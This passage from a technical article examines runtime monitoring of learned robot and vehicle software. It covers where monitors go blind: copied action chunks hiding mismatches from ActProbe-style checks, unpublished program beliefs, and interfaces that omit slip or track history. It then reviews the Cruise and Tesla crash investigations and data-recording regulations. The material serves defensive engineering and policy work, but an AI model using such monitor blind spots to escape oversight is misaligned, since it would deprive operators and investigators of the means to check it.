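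This makes the robot's movements smoother but weakens monitors that compare overlapping chunks, such as ActProbe. Suppose the robot executes 50 actions a second and a new chunk takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The policy copies the first ten actions of the new chunk from the old one, so they match. If the chunks overlap by 40 actions, the ten copies lower the average mismatch by a quarter. If they overlap only in those ten, as on Oishi and Ito's forklift, the mismatch stays near zero even if the robot turns back right after them. An engineer has to find out how many actions the policy copies and leave them out of the comparison.

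### State that a program never publishes

Conventional programs hide information too. A ROS 2 node can store any number of variables without publishing them. When the navigation node accepts a goal, the action's messages contain the goal and its status, but not the reason another program sent it.

Suppose the warehouse robot patrols the building at night, and a decision program chooses the route. The program keeps a list of beliefs, such as "aisle 6 is clear", and a safety rule allows the robot to enter an aisle only if the program believes the aisle is clear. The monitor receives the goal "drive to aisle 6". This message would be the same whether the program believed the aisle was clear or skipped the check because of a bug, so the monitor can't check the rule until a developer makes the program publish its beliefs.

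Even then, the program should send the goal and the belief in one message, because messages on separate topics can arrive out of order. The monitor can also use the published belief only to check whether the program followed its own rule. If the detector missed a person in aisle 6, the belief is false, but the monitor still approves the goal.

Testers depend on developers because they can't write a check for a variable that the program doesn't expose. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) found no clear guidance on designing ROS software so that others can check it during operation. Their paper, *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, presents eight guidelines for developers and twelve for testing teams. They compiled these from published research and open-source robot code, and robotics experts then reviewed them.

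### Interfaces that people can read

Some developers of two-speed robots keep the interface between the two networks readable. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot system, the slow network writes short commands such as "pick up one piece of whole wheat bread", and the company's π0 model carries them out. A monitor could check these commands against the customer's request, just as it could check a reasoning text.

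Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) reports tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Source of the commands for the fast policy | Instruction accuracy | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (one policy does everything) | 36 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 64 |
| Hi Robot's slow network | 76 | 81 |
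| Human expert | 100 | 89 |

In these tests, the readable interface was associated with better performance. However, the tests didn't include a version of Hi Robot whose two networks exchange a vector, so they don't show whether words work better than vectors. Xue and colleagues cite work by the robotics company AgiBot in which a vector interface improved performance.

In the last row, a human expert wrote the commands, which scored 100 for accuracy, but task progress reached only 89. A monitor that checked only the commands would have missed whatever went wrong during execution.

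KinetIQ has readable interfaces at two levels. One program gives the VLA goals in plain language, such as "lift the tote". The VLA turns each goal into target poses for body parts such as the hands or pelvis, and a whole-body controller carries them out. A monitor can check these poses directly, for example by calculating whether one would bring a hand too close to a person. Conventional code controls the arms and can enforce strict rules, such as keeping the hands a fixed distance apart while they hold a tote.

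Because of the clear boundaries between the levels, the leg controller treats arm movements as outside disturbances, so the robot can't swing its arms to regain its balance as a person would. Humanoid accepts this for now because it wants predictable robots, but it expects the boundaries to blur over time.

A readable interface can still leave out information a monitor needs. The whole-body controller is designed to hide the details of balancing from the levels above it. The target pose for the pelvis is the same whether the feet grip the floor or have started to slip, so a monitor that reads only target poses can't detect that the robot is about to fall.

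### Why developers leave information out

Bandwidth is one reason not to publish the full interface. At four bytes per number, the interface in GR00T N1.6 takes up about 877 kilobytes each time the slow network runs, while the 56 numbers of an action chunk take up 224 bytes. Publishing the full interface ten times a second would add about 70 Mbps of traffic, half as much as the depth images that overloaded a wireless link in Yu and colleagues' tests.

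Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets, because detailed internal data could help a competitor copy the policy. A simpler interface also lets engineers replace one component without rewriting the others.

Abstraction can also help the monitor. Engineers can write a rule about the event "the robot starts to lift the tote", but not about 219,136 unlabelled numbers. An interface harms monitoring only if it drops something that a safety rule needs. The Uber software's labels were a reasonable abstraction, but when an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which it also needed to predict the object's path.

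### Ways to repair an interface

The simplest fix is a side channel, an additional message with the missing information. For an object list, publishing four probabilities for each of 100 objects ten times a second adds only 16 kilobytes a second. A supplier could also publish the average of GR00T N1.6's 107 vectors, which is about 8 kilobytes per inference. ETHRC's probes worked with this average, although averaging may discard details that another rule needs.

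A side channel for vectors also requires a decoder that turns the numbers into something readable. LeVERB already has a suitable one, a small network that uses *z* and the robot's current pose during training to predict its next poses. A monitor could use this network to check a planned movement for collisions. But the predicted poses describe the movement the slow network specified, and the fast network, which developers train separately, may move the robot differently. The predictions may also be less accurate on a working robot, because *z* in training includes details from the true future movement that aren't available in operation.

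An engineer can instead train the policy to output a readable quantity. Helix's fast network outputs the percentage of the task that is complete. Humanoid's VLA estimates how many steps remain, and the higher-level program can retry or request help if the estimate stops falling. Like a progress probe, either value could reveal that a robot has stalled, but probably not that it is reaching smoothly for the wrong box.

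For conventional programs, a developer can add a query interface, such as a ROS 2 service that returns the program's current beliefs. It creates no traffic until the monitor sends a query, but the answer describes the program at the time of the query rather than at the time of the decision. If the robot entered aisle 6 two seconds ago, the belief behind that decision may have changed since. A query therefore suits slowly changing values, such as the map in use, better than the reasons for individual decisions.

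These repairs work only if somebody has noticed that information is missing. Interface contracts can help with that. A contract specifies what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, apply the idea to ROS:

1. Engineers draw a simplified model of the robot's nodes, in which they leave out less critical nodes or combine related ones.
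2. They write a contract for each node in a formal language called RCL, which also links the contract to the node's actual messages.
3. They use logical rules to combine the contracts and derive what the whole robot guarantees.
4. They check each node with a method that suits it, such as mathematical proof for a planner or testing for a learned component.
5. A tool called VANDA turns the contracts into monitors, which check them while the robot runs.

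In the Uber software, a contract for path prediction could have stated its assumption that every object comes with all its earlier positions. The component that supplied the tracks could not have guaranteed this, because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. Engineers would have found the conflict while combining the contracts, before the car drove on a public road. If they had overlooked it, a monitor could have reported a violation the first time any object's label changed.

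The method still relies on engineers to think of the right assumption, and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that engineers must check the contracts against the robot's actual requirements. If the simplified model leaves out a node, its contracts don't cover that node's hidden state. A monitor can check that a learned detector's message includes a probability for each label and that the probabilities add up to one, but it can't check from the message alone whether they are accurate.

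## Accident investigations and legal duties to record

After the 2018 Uber crash, investigators could reconstruct the software's changing labels because the car had stored them. After later accidents involving Cruise and Tesla cars, some investigators couldn't obtain the recordings or establish what people had seen in them, and information about whether software was driving was kept secret in some crash reports.

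### What the Cruise car concluded

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's behaviour, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines:

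| Seconds from impact | Event | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet | Considers only conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Predicts that neither will enter its path |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane | Doesn't brake |
| −0.25 | Something occupies the road ahead | Commands braking and steering |
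| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than 0.1 seconds | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | One wheel has turned differently from the others | Detects a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

Because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong at the moment of impact, the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact. The software located collisions by looking up where the objects it was tracking had been just before. The lidar sensors used for this could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracked position put her beside the car, so the software treated the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from accepting that position as a place to stop.

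Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the car came to rest, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Because the car had stored both the images and the software's outputs, investigators could trace the error to how the software interpreted the images.

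The recordings didn't settle whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary concludes that the car might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Koopman points to a calculation in the same report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact.

She was 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. If she lay still and the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, it needed 4.2 metres to stop. That left roughly 0.3 seconds for the software to detect her and the brakes to respond. Investigators can get the distances and speeds from the log, but they still have to decide how fast a reaction they can expect.

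Koopman's criticism of the second movement doesn't depend on that margin. The software had tracked a pedestrian nearby, lost her and then detected a collision. He argues that the car should at least have needed permission from its remote assistance staff before moving again.

### What people saw, and what regulators heard

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one of them saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two employees only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

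The car's most useful recording also reached people late. A 14-second video was available within minutes, but it ended before the car's second movement. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify employees until 6:28 a.m., when all the other data had uploaded. By then an engineer had worked out from remote assistance data that the car had probably dragged her.

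More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later that morning. Cruise tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the file a few hours later. Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. In the second report, Cruise stated that it had nothing new to add.

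California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of showing it a video that ended before the dragging, and suspended its driverless permit. Cruise employees maintained that they had played the full version. Investigators knew the car's speed to a tenth of a mile per hour, but a forensic review couldn't determine which video the employees had shown.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions.

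### A recording that Tesla couldn't find

The parties in the Benavides case disputed whether a recording existed. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

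Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its data into one file, a "collision snapshot", and sent it to Tesla. The file contained sensor video, messages from the car's internal network and the event data recorder's measurements (Electrek, 2025). After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice according to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui).

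For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the file. The police still had the car's Autopilot computer, but switching it on could have started a software update and overwritten the evidence. So in October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation.

A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

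The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path through them. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver.

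In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed, and in September the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

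The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since restricted access and he couldn't extract the data from a new crash today. If so, an injured person would depend on the manufacturer, which is also the defendant, for the evidence.

### Who was driving?

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin between the service's launch in June 2025 and early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Until May 2026, the public versions of the crash reports did not describe what happened, because Tesla had claimed confidentiality.

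Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the descriptions revealed remote operators were driving in at least two crashes. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

These two crashes were not failures of the driving software, so a test that counted them as such would wrongly mark a monitor down for missing them. A record therefore has to show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control at every moment. If a remote operator was driving, investigators also need the video the operator received and its delay, because the operator may have been steering by an old image.

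A public crash report can identify what was controlling the car but withhold other details. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on, but the public versions black out the description, the software version and the area where the system was meant to operate, so readers can't tell whether both cars were running the same version.

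A similar dispute in Europe concerns approval data rather than crash records. In April 2026, the Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires an attentive driver. RDW refuses to publish how it judged the system safe, saying this would reveal commercial secrets.

For *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed for this secrecy since late 2024. The Dutch regulator, RDW, told them it had done its own extensive testing and hadn't relied on Tesla's statistics, but didn't specify how it had measured safety. Outside experts can't check its reasoning, and other EU countries expected to vote on the system in October 2026.

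### Recording rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without constant driver supervision. It requires a data storage system that logs when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry must include the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The log must remain readable after an impact as severe as those in standard crash tests.

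When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so the storage period depends on the memory's capacity and how often the driver uses the system. National law determines who may read the log. The regulation doesn't require the log to include camera images or lists of detected objects. In a crash like Cruise's, such a log could show that software was driving and had detected a collision, but not the software's estimate of where the pedestrian was.

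China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires records of similar events, but also requires data about the vehicle, the automated system and the surroundings when a collision occurs. These data come closer to capturing a learned component's inputs and outputs, although the standard doesn't require a neural network's activations or weights.

US federal rules concentrate on reporting. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The first report was due within a day when Cruise filed its reports, but since June 2025 companies have had five days for the most serious crashes. The order calls for the software version and a description, though the public may not see either, as the Tesla reports show. It doesn't require a recorder in the car.

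If a manufacturer chooses to install an event data recorder, a separate US regulation, Part 563, sets the minimum data it must record, such as speed and braking just before a crash. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes that data the property of the car's owner or lessee. But Part 563 excludes video from its definition of event data, so the Act wouldn't have given anyone a right to the camera images in Tesla's snapshot.

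### Recording rules for robots

The warehouse robot isn't a road vehicle, so none of these rules applies to it. In the EU, it falls under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and contains two relevant storage periods:

- **Five years** for a log of interventions in the software and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale.
- **One year** for data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, in machines whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving".

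The second duty comes closest to requiring a record of a learned component's decisions, but it covers only software that performs a safety function. If a learned detector stops the robot when a person comes near, its decisions could fall under the rule. The VLA's choice of a box probably wouldn't, because picking the right box isn't a safety function. It's also unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights are fixed after training.

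Manufacturers keep both kinds of data only to prove that the machine meets the regulation, and only a national authority can request them for that purpose. The regulation gives an injured worker no direct access to the data. It also does not define "data on the decision-making process" precisely enough to guarantee that the records include the inputs, sampling noise and weights that engineers need to rerun a decision.

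The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Suppliers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. The Act doesn't specify which inputs or internal values a robot must log. Most of its duties don't apply directly to road vehicles. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

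None of these rules was written for humanoids. In the EU, a humanoid counts as machinery, so the same storage periods apply to it as to a robot bolted to the floor. But a humanoid can fall when its power fails, and the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the UN requirement that the log survive a crash. The manufacturer therefore decides whether to protect the memory from a fall and give the recorder its own battery.
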